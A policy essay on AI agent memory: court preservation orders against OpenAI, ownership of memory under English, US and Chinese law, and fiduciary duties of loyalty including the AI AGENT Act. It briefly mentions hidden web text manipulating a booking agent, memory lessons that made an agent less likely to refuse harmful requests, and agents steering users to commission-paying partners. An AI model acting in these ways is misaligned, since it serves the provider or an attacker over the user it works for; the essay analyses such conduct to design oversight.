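OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under what Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) describes as a negotiated change. Willison's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (2025) reports that the logs OpenAI had already saved stayed available, and that it still had to keep data from any accounts the Times flagged. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it still held some user data from April to September of that year,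 and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it.

The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news outlets 20 million chats with identifying details removed. She rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for conversations involving the outlets and produce only those, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI complied. In March, Wang ordered it to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, as reported in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

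On July 9, 2026, the outlets asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In their memorandum, the News Plaintiffs (2026) argue that OpenAI misdescribed large collections of logs that were already searchable and stripped of identifying details, and that this forced them to accept the sample of 20 million. These are one side's allegations. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the Times of invading the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case.

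There is a reasonable argument for the original order, since in May 2025 the outlets couldn't say which chats would matter, and nobody can recover a permanently deleted chat. But the order burdened a vast number of people outside the dispute.

The design firm's case should need a much narrower court order, because everyone knows which agent made the payment and when. If the memory has good provenance, a court could freeze one record, its history and the actions linked to it, while other users' deletions continued. Without provenance, the court might have to freeze the firm's whole memory and perhaps the provider's logs. Keeping better histories can therefore protect privacy, even though those histories add to the data held about people.

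That benefit depends on limiting how long the histories are kept, which rules out a log that nobody can alter. One compromise is to erase a record's contents on request, unless a specific legal hold applies, but keep an entry showing only when the record existed and who changed it. The entry would help establish that a deletion took place.

### Limits on inspectors

An agent's memory can be more revealing than the chats it came from, because it gathers years of conclusions about someone's health, money and relationships in one place. It also describes colleagues and relatives who never used the agent. Giving overseers broad access would expose all these people to catch a few dangerous records, and the overseers could misuse or leak what they read.

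In the OpenAI case, Wang relied on removing identifying details and on a protective order limiting use of the logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports her view that OpenAI had failed to show how users' privacy was at risk with both in place. Removing identifying details would work less well for agent memory. A profile that mentions a rare illness, a small employer and a child's school may identify someone even without a name. Tracing a harm also requires identities, because without names nobody can work out who could have corrected a record. Records without names are better suited to broader questions, such as how often agents save bank details from emails.

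A better protection is to allow access only after a defined trigger, such as a reported loss, a court order or a serious safety alert, and only to the records connected with it. The investigator in the payment case would see the history of the account number but not the bookkeeper's medical appointments. But gradual changes may never set off a trigger. An agent that becomes slightly more generous with refunds each week might not prompt a single complaint. Overseers could look for such problems by checking the records' labels and totals without opening the contents. For example, they could count how many payment instructions came from unverified sources.

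Someone independent should decide what is relevant when the provider and the injured party have opposing interests. OpenAI wanted to run the search itself, and the news outlets now accuse it of misrepresenting what it could search. The court chose instead to give the outlets millions of unrelated chats. A neutral examiner could have run an agreed search on OpenAI's systems and released only the results. This would cost money and might take longer, and the examiner would need enough technical skill to avoid relying on the provider's account of its own system.

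A log should also record which inspector opened which memory, when, why and under whose authority. The user would normally be notified, with a delay if immediate notice could damage an investigation. OpenAI took a related precaution when it produced the 20 million chats, using access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. Such controls prevent some misuse, and a log helps people discover misuse that the controls miss. But the log will do little to protect users unless someone outside the inspecting body reads it and can withdraw an inspector's access.

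## Should users own their agents' memory?

Users should own their agents' memory only in a limited sense. Ownership would help them against companies they have no contract with, such as a data broker that buys a leaked copy. But ordinary owners can sell their property, keep others away from it and destroy it, which is a problem when an agent's memory contains other people's secrets or evidence of harm.

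### What owners can do

Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of rights. The owner of a bicycle can ride it, stop other people from riding it, sell it, and get it back from a thief. These are rights to use, exclude, transfer and recover, and a person can have some without the others. A tenant, for example, can live in a flat and keep strangers out of it but can't sell it.

Property rights differ from contract rights mainly in who has to respect them. According to *Digital Assets* (2023), from the Law Commission of England and Wales, property rights are in principle "good against the whole world", while personal rights bind only someone who has taken on a legal duty. Suppose a provider promises to keep a user's memory confidential, and one of its employees sells a copy to a data broker. The user can sue the provider for breaking its promise, but has no contract with the broker. A user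 who owned the memory could also make a claim against the broker. Ownership would also help if the provider went bankrupt, because the user could ask for the memory back instead of joining the queue of creditors.

Memory is harder to own than a bicycle because people can copy it.

| Right | With a bicycle | With a memory record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | One person rides it at a time | Any number of agents can use copies at once |
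| Exclude | A lock keeps everyone else off | Access controls work until someone makes a copy |
| Transfer | The seller no longer has it | The seller may keep a copy and still knows the contents |
| Recover | The owner has it back and the thief has nothing | The owner gets a file back, but other copies may remain |

The right to recover a record would be of little use without a right to make others delete their copies. Even then, a provider could delete a record and infer it again from the user's next few messages. Owning the old record would not stop the agent from acting on the new one.

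Something that is easy to copy can still be property. Copyright, for example, gives authors exclusive rights in books that anyone can photocopy. But it protects the way someone expresses a fact, not the fact itself, so a company could reword "User is allergic to peanuts" and keep using it. A right strong enough to prevent this would give someone control over a fact, and a waiter who had heard about the allergy might need permission to warn the kitchen.

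### What English courts treat as property

English judges have refused to treat taking confidential information as theft. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student took an exam paper, read it and returned it. Since he never meant to keep the paper, prosecutors charged him with stealing the confidential information in it, and lost. The judges hardly explained why, but the Court of Appeal gave two reasons in *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026). Knowledge exists in people's heads, separately from any document that records it, and passing it on doesn't deprive anyone of it. Someone who secretly reads a user's memory records therefore probably hasn't stolen them, but may have broken laws on computer misuse or confidentiality.

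Judges took a similar view of databases in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014). Datateam, a magazine publisher, had hired Your Response to manage its subscriber list. After a dispute over fees, Your Response refused to give Datateam access to the database until it paid. Olswang's *Tangible vs intangible* explains that a car mechanic can keep a customer's car until the customer pays for the repair. Your Response claimed the same right over the database.

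Your Response lost because the judges held that nobody can possess electronic information the way a mechanic possesses a car. Out-Law's *Information held in electronic databases not property which can be possessed* quotes Lord Justice Floyd as saying that the law has treated the physical medium and rights such as copyright as property, but "the information itself has never been". Datateam won because Your Response had broken their contract by withholding a copy.

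An AI provider that locked a user out of their agent's memory over an unpaid subscription would have the same trouble claiming a property right to do so. But the user couldn't rely on property rights either, so their claim to a copy would depend on statutory access rights and on a contract that the provider wrote.

In December 2025, the UK Parliament passed the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Traditionally, the law there recognized two kinds of personal property: physical things such as gold bars, and rights that people can enforce only through a court, such as debts. Under the act, something can be property even if it is neither. Ministers deliberately left the courts to decide which digital assets qualify, according to the UK government's factsheet *Property (Digital Assets Etc.) Bill*.

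The act removes one obstacle to owning a memory record but leaves a bigger one. The Law Commission, which recommended the legislation, looks for things that are *rivalrous*, meaning that one person's use necessarily interferes with another's. A bitcoin is rivalrous because Bob can't spend it once Alice has, but Bob's agent can read a copy of Alice's seat preference without affecting her agent's use of it. The Law Commission concluded that digital files in their present form can't be property, and Out-Law's *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions* reports that the Commission thought the same of most digital records and email accounts. An agent's memory usually consists of files and records like these.

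*Lakeman* shows how something digital can qualify as property. Prosecutors accused a developer at Jagex, which makes the online game Old School RuneScape, of taking about 705 billion "gold pieces", with a trading value of £543,123, from 68 players' accounts and selling them outside the game. The Court of Appeal held that gold pieces are property a person can steal. It distinguished each piece from the data representing it, because copying the data doesn't create a second piece to spend. Wiggin's *From loot to litigation* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court refused permission to appeal.

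Unlike gold pieces, most memory records can be copied, and a copied allergy record works as well as the original. A permission that an agent can use only once is more like gold, because after it is used, no one else can use it. Control of the memory store is also more like gold, because many people can read copies of a user's memory, but the agent acts on only one version. If an intruder raises the spending limit in that version from $50 to $5,000, the user's limit no longer has any effect. Property would therefore fit control over what the agent reads better than it fits the records themselves.

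English courts might not accept even that. Solicitors Journal's *Digital property law risks overreach after 2025 Act* (2026) argues that the judges in *Lakeman* confused control with rivalrousness. A password gives a player control of some gold, but the gold is still an entry in a database that Jagex can change. The article warns that the judges' reasoning would also make email accounts property, which the courts have denied. The same objection applies to a memory store on a provider's servers.

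The Court of Appeal answered the point about Jagex's control by comparing it to lending someone a candle while keeping the right to burn it. Either person can burn the candle, but once one has, the other can't. On this view, a provider's power to delete a user's agent memory wouldn't stop the user from having something exclusive until the provider deleted it.

*Lakeman* concerned only theft, and the judges stressed that something can be property in a criminal case without giving anyone a claim in a civil one. For example, one drug dealer can steal illegal drugs from another, but the victim can't sue to get them back. An intruder might therefore be convicted of stealing an agent's memory even if the user has no property claim against the provider. The judges also held that Jagex's terms could not settle whether the gold was property for a theft charge. So a provider's terms might not prevent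 a prosecution, even if they say that users don't own their agents' memory.

New Zealand's Supreme Court went further in *Dixon* (2015), holding that a bar's CCTV files were property under a computer-crime law because they were identifiable, valuable and transferable. A memory file would easily pass that test, but the judges in *Lakeman* saw some force in academic criticism of *Dixon* and did not find the decision helpful.

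### American claims over lost data

US courts have been more willing to protect electronic records, through a claim called conversion, which lets owners sue someone who wrongly takes or disposes of their property. *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a case in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, concerned the domain name sex.com, which Gary Kremen had registered for free. A con man sent the registrar, Network Solutions, a forged letter giving up the name, and the company transferred it to him without contacting Kremen. A court ordered the con man to pay Kremen $65 million, but he moved money offshore and became a fugitive, so Kremen sued Network Solutions.

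Kremen's breach-of-contract claim against the company failed because he had paid nothing for the name, but his property claim survived. The judges found that a domain name met all three conditions for property: it could be defined precisely, one person could control it exclusively, and Kremen had a legitimate claim to that exclusivity.

A contract claim by people who use an AI assistant for free might meet the same objection, although a provider that trains on their chats gets more from them than Network Solutions got from Kremen. If the provider gave an impostor control of someone's account, the user could argue that the account resembles a domain name. It is easy to define, and the user's login keeps out everyone except the provider. A single inferred memory would do worse under the Ninth Circuit's test. The user's claim to exclusivity is weaker because the provider's model generated the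 memory, several companies may have copies, and it may describe somebody else.

The New York case of Louis Thyroff is even closer to a dispute over an agent's memory. He sold insurance for Nationwide using a computer system he leased from the company. According to Mondaq's *New York Recognizes Claim for Conversion of Business and Personal Records*, he also kept personal emails on it, and Nationwide's software uploaded everything to the company each day. When Nationwide ended the relationship, it took back the system and cut off his access to the data.

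Thyroff's contract claim failed too, according to the Second Circuit's decision in *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mut. Ins. Co.* (2007). But the federal judges asked New York's highest court whether state law allowed a claim for the conversion of electronic data, and it said yes. The law firm Simpson Thacher notes that the court carefully limited its decision to the kind of data in the case.

An employee who loses a workplace agent is in much the same position. The employer controls the system that holds two years of notes about clients, mixed with reminders about a child's school. *Thyroff* gives the employee an argument for recovering the personal notes, at least in New York. But Thyroff complained that Nationwide had shut him out of his records, so the case is less useful to a user who gets the records back and objects that the provider has kept a copy.

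### China's three data rights

China's government has tried to avoid deciding who owns data. Policy guidelines from December 2022, widely known as the "Data Twenty", separate three rights: to hold data, to process and use it, and to operate data products, which includes earning money from them. A company can have one of these rights without the others, and it needs a person's authorization to handle their personal data.

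A storage company could hold an agent's memory records and the provider could process them to book a flight, but neither could turn them into a product to sell. Dividing the rights this way fits how agents work better than giving them all to one owner, because an external store already separates holding records from using them.

But the government wrote the guidelines largely to encourage a market in data, and the three rights mainly determine what businesses can do with it. They don't establish who can correct a false memory or suspend a dangerous one. The guidelines are also policy, not a statute, so a user couldn't simply sue under them to get a record back.

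### Memory as Asset

Pan, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Memory as Asset*, propose building ownership into the memory software itself. Their paper is an early draft of a design, and they report no deployed system or test. It rests on three principles:

- "Memory in Hand" means that people own and control their memory, even if a provider stores it in encrypted form.
- "Memory Group" means that owners can share selected records. A family could share allergies and calendars while each member kept everything else private.
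- "Memory Evolution" means that agents combine their own records with records from others to produce new knowledge.

Pan and colleagues think existing systems achieve at most two of these at once. Local storage gives people control but isolates their records, while shared systems tend to weaken control. Their answer is to attach the owner's rules to each record, which they write as

*m* = (*c*, *e*, *o*, *π*, *v*)

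Here *c* is the content, *e* is information about its context, *o* is the owner, *π* is the policy on who may access it, and *v* is its version. On an exchange network, agents would search for records that other people offer, check that they have permission, and then share, license or trade them. For example, an experienced electrician could license notes on finding faults for a beginner's agent to use.

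When the beginner's agent acquires the electrician's record *m*<sub>j</sub>, it updates its memory as follows:

*M*<sub>e,t+1</sub> = *E*(*M*<sub>p,t</sub> ∥ (*M*<sub>e,t</sub> ∪ *m*<sub>j</sub>))

*M*<sub>p,t</sub> is the beginner's personal memory at time *t*, and *M*<sub>e,t</sub> is the memory the agent has already derived from experience. The agent adds the electrician's record to the derived memory and combines the result with the personal memory (∥). It then applies *E*, which reasons over and summarizes this combination to produce the new derived memory.

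The electrician would probably lose ownership at this step. Pan and colleagues say the exchange preserves ownership and permissions, but they don't explain how either would survive when one person's notes are merged into another person's summary. If the electrician later found a dangerous mistake in the original record, recalling that record wouldn't correct the summary.

The draft is also inconsistent about who owns the memory. Its design goals give ownership to individuals, but its description of the storage system gives each record to the agent that generated or acquired it. Today's AI agents can't legally own anything, so giving them the records could favor the company that runs the agent.

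Pan and colleagues assume that a filter removes harmful memory before storage, but they don't say how the filter would recognize it. In the payment case, the filter would have to know that an email about a supplier's new bank account was false. It would also have to catch lessons that look useful, like the ones from ordinary software repairs that made Shao and colleagues' agent less likely to refuse harmful requests.

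Finally, each record has a field for its owner but none for the people it describes.

### Who owns a record about a partner's illness?

Suppose that over several weeks, Maya asks her agent to move a dinner because her partner, Daniel, is exhausted, to suggest meals that are easy on the stomach, and to find parking near a hospital every other Tuesday. The provider's model saves a new inference to memory: "User's partner is probably having chemotherapy." Maya never said so, and Daniel has never used the agent.

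Maya wrote the messages, and the record is in her agent's memory. But if she owned the record outright, she could show it to Daniel's employer or sell it to a data broker. She might do neither while they were together, but she might change her mind after a bitter separation.

Guessing a stranger's diagnosis shouldn't give a company ownership of it. The provider could argue that its model produced the record, but that is a reason to protect the model. Granting ownership on that basis would also reward providers for inferring as much as they could about everyone their users mention.

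Daniel has the most to lose, especially if the guess is wrong and he was only visiting a friend in hospital. But if he owned every record about himself, he could erase Maya's plans for her own life, including the Tuesdays she keeps free to drive him. He could also claim the pages of her diary that mention him. Joint ownership would require every owner's agreement, which might be impossible to get after a separation or for a record about a dinner with eight guests.

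Under English law, probably nobody owns the information. Daniel still has some protection, because courts can stop people from revealing a secret without deciding who owns it. The prosecutors in *Oxford v Moss* cited civil cases that protected marital secrets, but these didn't persuade the judges that information was property. Where European data-protection law applies, Daniel could also ask the provider for the record and dispute it.

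It is more useful to decide what each of them may do with the record. Maya's agent needs to know that she is busy every other Tuesday and wants mild food. It can store both as Maya's own plans and preferences, and do its job without storing a diagnosis. Maya could tell it to remember the illness if she wants its help caring for Daniel. Neither she nor the provider should then be able to sell that record or send it to another company without Daniel's consent.

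The agent shouldn't ask Maya to confirm Daniel's diagnosis, even though asking the user is normally a sensible way to check an inferred memory. Daniel may not have told her, and the question would reveal it. To ask Daniel instead, the provider would have to identify and contact someone who isn't its customer, and so collect more information about him. The safest default is for agents not to save guesses about other people's health.

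### Selling memory and signing it away

Ownership could leave users with less control than they have now, because owners can usually give up what they own. A provider could write terms that say users own their agents' memory but also have them grant the provider a permanent license to use it for any purpose, and most people would probably agree to them.

The UK government lists other consequences of property status as benefits: people can inherit property, use it as security for a loan, and claim it when a business that owes them money fails. These consequences make sense for crypto-tokens. But if an agent's memory were property, a lender could take years of someone's private notes after a missed payment, or children could inherit a parent's conversations about therapy.

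A supporter of full ownership could reply that companies already get this information for free, and that ownership would at least make them ask and pay for it. That might help some people, but the payments would probably be small, because one person's seat preferences are worth very little on their own and a provider could refuse to serve anyone who asked for more. Users also can't judge a fair price, since they don't know what a future model could infer from the records they sell.

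Legislators could instead make ownership inalienable, so that users could license their memory to others but couldn't transfer ownership or waive their basic rights. A license would cover a stated purpose and expire after a set time, and the user could cancel it. Providers couldn't require users to grant a license that the service doesn't need. The ban on transfers would prevent some sales that users want to make. An exception for working knowledge that identifies nobody would let the electrician sell the notes on faults without letting Maya sell Daniel's diagnosis.

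These limits would need to bind everyone who later received the memory, because a contract with the provider wouldn't bind a broker. The Law Commission thinks courts can develop a defense for someone who buys a crypto-token in good faith without knowing that another person has a claim to it. Such a defense helps a token market work, but for memory it could let a company keep a copy it unknowingly bought from a thief. Legislators should therefore exclude personal memory from the defense and require recipients to delete the memory once they learn where it came from.

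### Owning a dangerous memory

An owner's right to exclude others could also obstruct safety oversight. For example, a gym's sales agent might learn that more people join when it doesn't mention the cancellation fee. A gym that owned the memory and liked the results would have no reason to remove the lesson. If a regulator asked to see the memory, the gym could reply that it is private property. If the gym had the only copy, it could also delete the memory before anyone obtained a court order.

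Property law limits what owners can do. Police can search a house with a warrant, and the owner of a car with faulty brakes can't insist on driving it. Owning an agent's memory wouldn't have to include a right to keep using it after an overseer had shown it was dangerous.

Calling memory property could still slow intervention. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, so a company might demand compensation if ordered to delete its agent's memory. The company might well lose, because courts have long let governments stop dangerous uses of property without paying, but the dispute would take time. Suspending a record while preserving a copy would reduce the problem, because the company could get the record back if the overseer was wrong.

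A law that granted limited ownership could set out the differences in advance:

| Power | Ordinary owner | Limited owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use a record | Yes, within the general law | Yes, unless an overseer has suspended it |
| License it | On any terms | For a stated purpose and period, with a right to cancel |
| Sell it | Yes | Only working knowledge that identifies nobody |
| Share sensitive records about others | Yes, unless another law forbids it | Only with the consent of the person described |
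| Delete it | Yes, unless a court has ordered otherwise | Yes, unless the owner knows it is evidence of a harm or a legal hold applies |
| Refuse an inspection | Yes, without a warrant or similar power | Yes, unless a defined trigger makes the record relevant |

With so many restrictions, this may no longer be ownership. The user would keep the right to use the memory, exclude most other people from it, and make claims against strangers and bankrupt providers. Legislators could grant those rights without calling them property. That might be wiser, since the word "property" could encourage courts to apply rules on sale, debt and inheritance that suit other assets.

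Users would have to enforce these rights themselves, whatever the law called them. Maya would need to discover that a broker had a copy of a record, prove that it came from her agent's memory, and pay a lawyer to pursue a company that might have paid a few cents for it. Daniel would find this even harder because he doesn't know the record exists.

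## Should AI companies owe users a duty of loyalty over memory?

AI companies should owe users a duty of loyalty over memory, because users can't see most of what a company does with their records. But the duty will be hard to enforce unless companies have to log the options their agents rejected. The duty also protects only the user, so it needs limits that protect everyone else.

Under a duty of loyalty, the provider would keep the memory, as most providers do today, but would have to use it for the user's benefit. That would make the provider a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act in another person's interests within a defined relationship, as lawyers and trustees are. Fiduciaries can't put their own interests, or anyone else's, ahead of those of the person they serve. If a client tells her lawyer that she plans to buy a plot of land, the lawyer can't buy it first and sell it to her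 at a profit.

Fiduciary duties would spare users like Maya some of the investigating they would have to do under ownership. A fiduciary normally has to keep accounts and explain its own conduct, which makes sense when it has nearly all the evidence.

### Information fiduciaries and their critics

Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, applied the idea to online companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that users depend on these companies somewhat as they depend on doctors and lawyers. Users hand over sensitive information because the companies invite their trust, and they can't check what happens to it. Balkin wanted the companies to owe fiduciary duties, though narrower ones than a doctor's, since users know many online services make money from data. He also thought such duties could survive a free-speech challenge in the US, where the law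 already limits what doctors and lawyers may reveal about their patients and clients.

Balkin and the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain proposed that companies should pass on personal data only to others that accept similar rules (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). This rule would give users some of the protection against data brokers that makes property rights attractive.

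The comparison with lawyers suits AI agents better than it suits social networks, which show people content. An agent spends its user's money and writes to others in the user's name, much as a broker or personal assistant does.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen criticized Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders, and Khan and Pozen doubted that a company that profits from exploiting its users' data could also put those users first. They compared such a company to a doctor who earns most of his income by helping others market products to his patients. Telling that doctor to be loyal would not change how he earns his income, so his incentives would stay the same. They also feared that a vague duty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures,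 such as breaking up dominant companies or banning some uses of data.

Balkin argued on the question of shareholders that directors must already obey laws that reduce profits, and a duty to users would be another such law. This is convincing for clear violations, since no director can lawfully order staff to break a statute, but less convincing for the many small decisions about memory that outsiders never see, such as how long to keep a record or which preferences to infer. Managers under pressure to raise revenue will tend to decide unclear cases in the company's favor.

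In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog challenged the business model by proposing to forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Because the duty covers design, a company whose product makes money only by working against its users would have to change the product. How much this achieves depends on the courts, since a judge who accepted that personalized advertising helps users find things they want would leave the doctor's business largely unchanged.

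Portability is a good test of whether a duty of loyalty would change how companies handle memory. A lawyer whose client leaves generally has to hand over the client's file, and a loyal provider would do the same with a user's memory, including the inferred records and their sources. Khan and Pozen could fairly respond that companies won't do this until a law specifically requires it, so the change would come from that law rather than from the duty of loyalty.

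### A $500 budget and a $25 difference

Suppose Priya's agent remembers that she has a $500 hotel budget for a trip to Boston. It finds two similar rooms for the same nights, one for $425 and one for $450. The hotel with the $450 room pays the agent's provider a commission, and the agent books that room. Priya is pleased to be $50 under budget.

The agent kept to her limit, so it followed her instructions. If the commission influenced the choice, the provider breached its duty of loyalty. But the same booking could have had other causes, and each requires different evidence.

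| Why the agent chose the $450 room | Duty breached | Record that would help prove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider ranked the partner higher because of the commission | Loyalty | The ranking rules, the partner agreement and a list of both offers |
| The agent never looked at the cheaper room | Care, if a competent search would have found it | A log of the searches and results |
| Hidden text on the hotel's page manipulated the agent | Care, if the provider failed to take reasonable precautions | A saved copy of the page |
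| The agent revealed the $500 budget and the hotel raised its price | Confidentiality, and loyalty if the provider gained from it | The messages sent to the hotel and its earlier price |
| Priya had asked for free cancellation, which only this room offered | None | Her stated preference, dated before the booking |

An investigator could rerun the booking without the commission, just as one could rerun the wrong payment without a memory record. The FTC could also compare thousands of bookings to see whether the agent chooses partners more often than equally good competitors. Few people would sue over a $25 overcharge, but across a million bookings it adds up to $25 million.

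Goodman warns that it may be hard to tell a plausible but mistaken inference from self-preferencing, where a company favors its own interests. Memory makes this harder because the provider could point to an inferred record that Priya "values flexible cancellation" and claim that the agent was serving her. Provenance would show whether that record existed before the booking and what it was based on.

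Disloyal choices can also distort the memory itself. If the agent books the partner hotel three times, it may infer and record that Priya prefers that chain. Booking the partner on the fourth trip then looks like following her preference. The duty of loyalty therefore has to cover what the provider's software writes to memory as well as how the agent uses it. One useful rule would bar an agent from treating its own choices as evidence of the user's taste until the user confirms them.

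Telling Priya that the provider "may earn a commission" wouldn't solve this. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford HAI brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that consumers may never see the options an agent passed over. Their main example is Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which makes recommendations from a user's full shopping history. Amazon has reasons to steer users toward its advertising partners, and it doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives.

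### How a company comes to owe the duty

A company can take on fiduciary duties by agreeing to act for someone under that person's direction, by promising the duties in a contract, or because a statute imposes them. The first route looks unpromising for users of today's AI products. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. The terms warn users about relying on the output, disclaim warranties and cap the company's liability. Paying for a higher tier generally buys more access without changing these terms. Greenwood concludes that the terms keep an agency relationship from forming, which blocks the most natural legal path to fiduciary duties.

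He prefers contracts in which a company makes specific promises that others can check, such as to tell the user whenever a seller's payment influences a recommendation. A business that builds an agent on another company's model could make these promises even if the model's developer would not.

Greenwood's evidence that companies can take on such a duty comes from software for lawyers. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a US appeals court extended attorney-client privilege to outsiders who act as a lawyer's agents in helping the lawyer give legal advice. Companies that sell to law firms therefore often agree to act as confidential agents and to limit what they do with client data. Consumer terms include no similar commitments. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the court held that privilege didn't protect material about his case that a criminal defendant had prepared on his own initiative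 with the public version of Claude.

But law firms can refuse to buy a product that endangers their clients' secrets. Priya has much less bargaining power, and a provider that promised loyalty could later rewrite its terms. A statute would be more reliable, particularly one that stops companies from asking users to waive the duty.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a discussion draft of such a statute, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), on June 29, 2026, and introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21. The bill would let users appoint an AI agent to act for them on large online platforms, and would require the platforms to let these agents in. In return, the agents and their providers would owe duties to users. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) summarizes the aim as agents that "act with a duty of loyalty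 to their user".

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the introduced bill combines these access rights with FTC registration and fiduciary-style duties that users can't waive. The details below come from the June draft.

| | What the June draft requires | What it would mean for memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties | No benefit to the agent at the user's expense; no reasonably foreseeable harm to the user; nothing contrary to the user's directions or reasonable expectations; ordinary care | The agent could use Priya's budget to find a room, but not to steer her to a partner |
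| Data limits | Use only as reasonably necessary for the service; no advertising, behavioral profiling, sale or other secondary commercial use | Training a general-purpose model on users' records would probably be illegal |
| Records | A real-time record of the agent's actions, available to the user | The log would show the $450 booking, but might omit the $425 offer |
| Registration | Providers register with the FTC before their agents use the platforms' interfaces | The FTC or an approved certifier would review the provider within 180 days |
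| Enforcement | FTC fines that count each affected user separately, and removal from the register | Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue |

The data limits are the best answer to Khan and Pozen, because they restrict how the provider can make money. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the introduced bill to push providers away from behavioral advertising and toward subscriptions or flat fees. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office, a provider might still earn money from affiliate links if its agent doesn't put its own interests above the consumer's. The provider could therefore accept a commission on Priya's room if the agent would have chosen that room anyway.

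The draft covers any agent that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a platform that has more than 50 million US customers. Its data limits then apply to everything the user gives the agent and everything the agent accesses for them, wherever it uses that information. The draft would therefore protect the therapy notes in the memory of Priya's agent if she has authorized it to shop on Amazon, but not if it only manages her appointments with a small clinic, even though the notes are just as sensitive.

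Under the draft, an AI service can count as a large platform, so a user of a chatbot with more than 50 million US customers could appoint another company's agent to manage their account settings. Those might include the memory settings, in which case the user wouldn't have to find and delete old records themselves.

The draft has several gaps that matter for memory:

- **Inferences.** The data limits cover data "provided to it by a user, or accessed on a user's behalf". A conclusion that the agent reached itself is arguably neither. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that agents can infer illness, money trouble or immigration status from data they gathered for unrelated tasks.
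- **Who benefits.** The ban on self-dealing refers to a benefit to the agent, which the draft defines as software. In Priya's case, the company receives the commission. A court would probably read the ban to include the company, and steering her would breach her reasonable expectations anyway, but Congress could easily name the provider.
- **Isolated violations.** The draft attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider. It is less clear about a single one, so Priya's case might lead nowhere until the FTC found others like it.
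- **Browser agents.** Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the introduced bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and visit a platform as if they were the user.
- **People who run their own agents.** The draft counts them as providers, so someone with an agent on a laptop might have to register with the FTC before it could use a platform's interface.

The action log would also need to record more than the draft requires. To prove disloyalty, Priya needs the offers the agent considered, the memory records it retrieved and the instructions that affected its ranking. Even that won't reveal everything that influenced the model, and Goodman adds that when a system has several agents, it can be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. But the provider can log prices, payments and retrieved records without understanding the model's reasoning.

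Goodman also doubts that the FTC is independent enough for the job. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire members of independent agencies. A registration system run by a politicized FTC could favor some companies' agents over others. The draft partly guards against this by allowing independent certifiers, which couldn't get most of their revenue from a single provider or platform. But certified providers would be presumed to comply, so a careless certifier could make a disloyal provider harder to punish.

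U.S. Senate records list Warner as the only sponsor and show that the bill went to the Commerce Committee, where it was still pending later in July. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 3570* (2025) describes an earlier, broader bill that would impose duties on online service providers over the user data they collect and use, whether or not they offer an agent.

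### Stanford HAI's broader proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the duty of loyalty to companies that train the underlying models and to companies that offer agents to consumers. This suits agents shaped by several companies. If a model developer trained its model to favor certain sellers, the hotel-booking company might not know. Warner's draft holds the company that operates or offers the agent responsible, but that company may not be able to see or correct what happened in training.

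They want the duty to apply in consumer settings generally, and particularly in areas such as finance and health care. Memory makes it hard to separate high-stakes services from the rest. A calendar agent may record a year of hospital appointments, and a shopping agent may read the same memory. A law that covered only health and finance products might therefore miss the most sensitive records.

Their duty also applies "within the scope of the delegated task". That limit is sensible for most services, but a memory record outlasts the task. Once the agent has booked Priya's room, the provider still knows how much she was willing to pay and could use that figure next year. For memory, the duty should last as long as the provider keeps the record or anything derived from it.

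Genasci Smith and colleagues call for action by technical standards bodies, federal regulators and Congress. Some of this could happen without a new statute. The FTC can already prohibit unfair practices, and has used that power against apps that collected data improperly and against manipulative designs. Its endorsement guidelines require companies to disclose connections that could affect how much weight people give a recommendation. In theory they cover a commission from a partner hotel, but it isn't clear how the FTC will enforce them when an agent makes the purchase.

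### Testing agents for loyalty

Greenwood has built an open-source test of whether agents keep promises of loyalty. The agent receives a contract that spells out its duties and a file with the user's spending limits, approved sellers and preferences. This file serves much the same purpose as the permissions and preferences in an agent's memory. The agent then faces 47 scenarios, 40 involving consumers and 7 involving businesses.

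Seven rule-based scorers check specific points, such as whether a seller's payments influenced the agent's choice. A language model then judges whether the whole response met the expected standard. Greenwood ran the test in April 2026 on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

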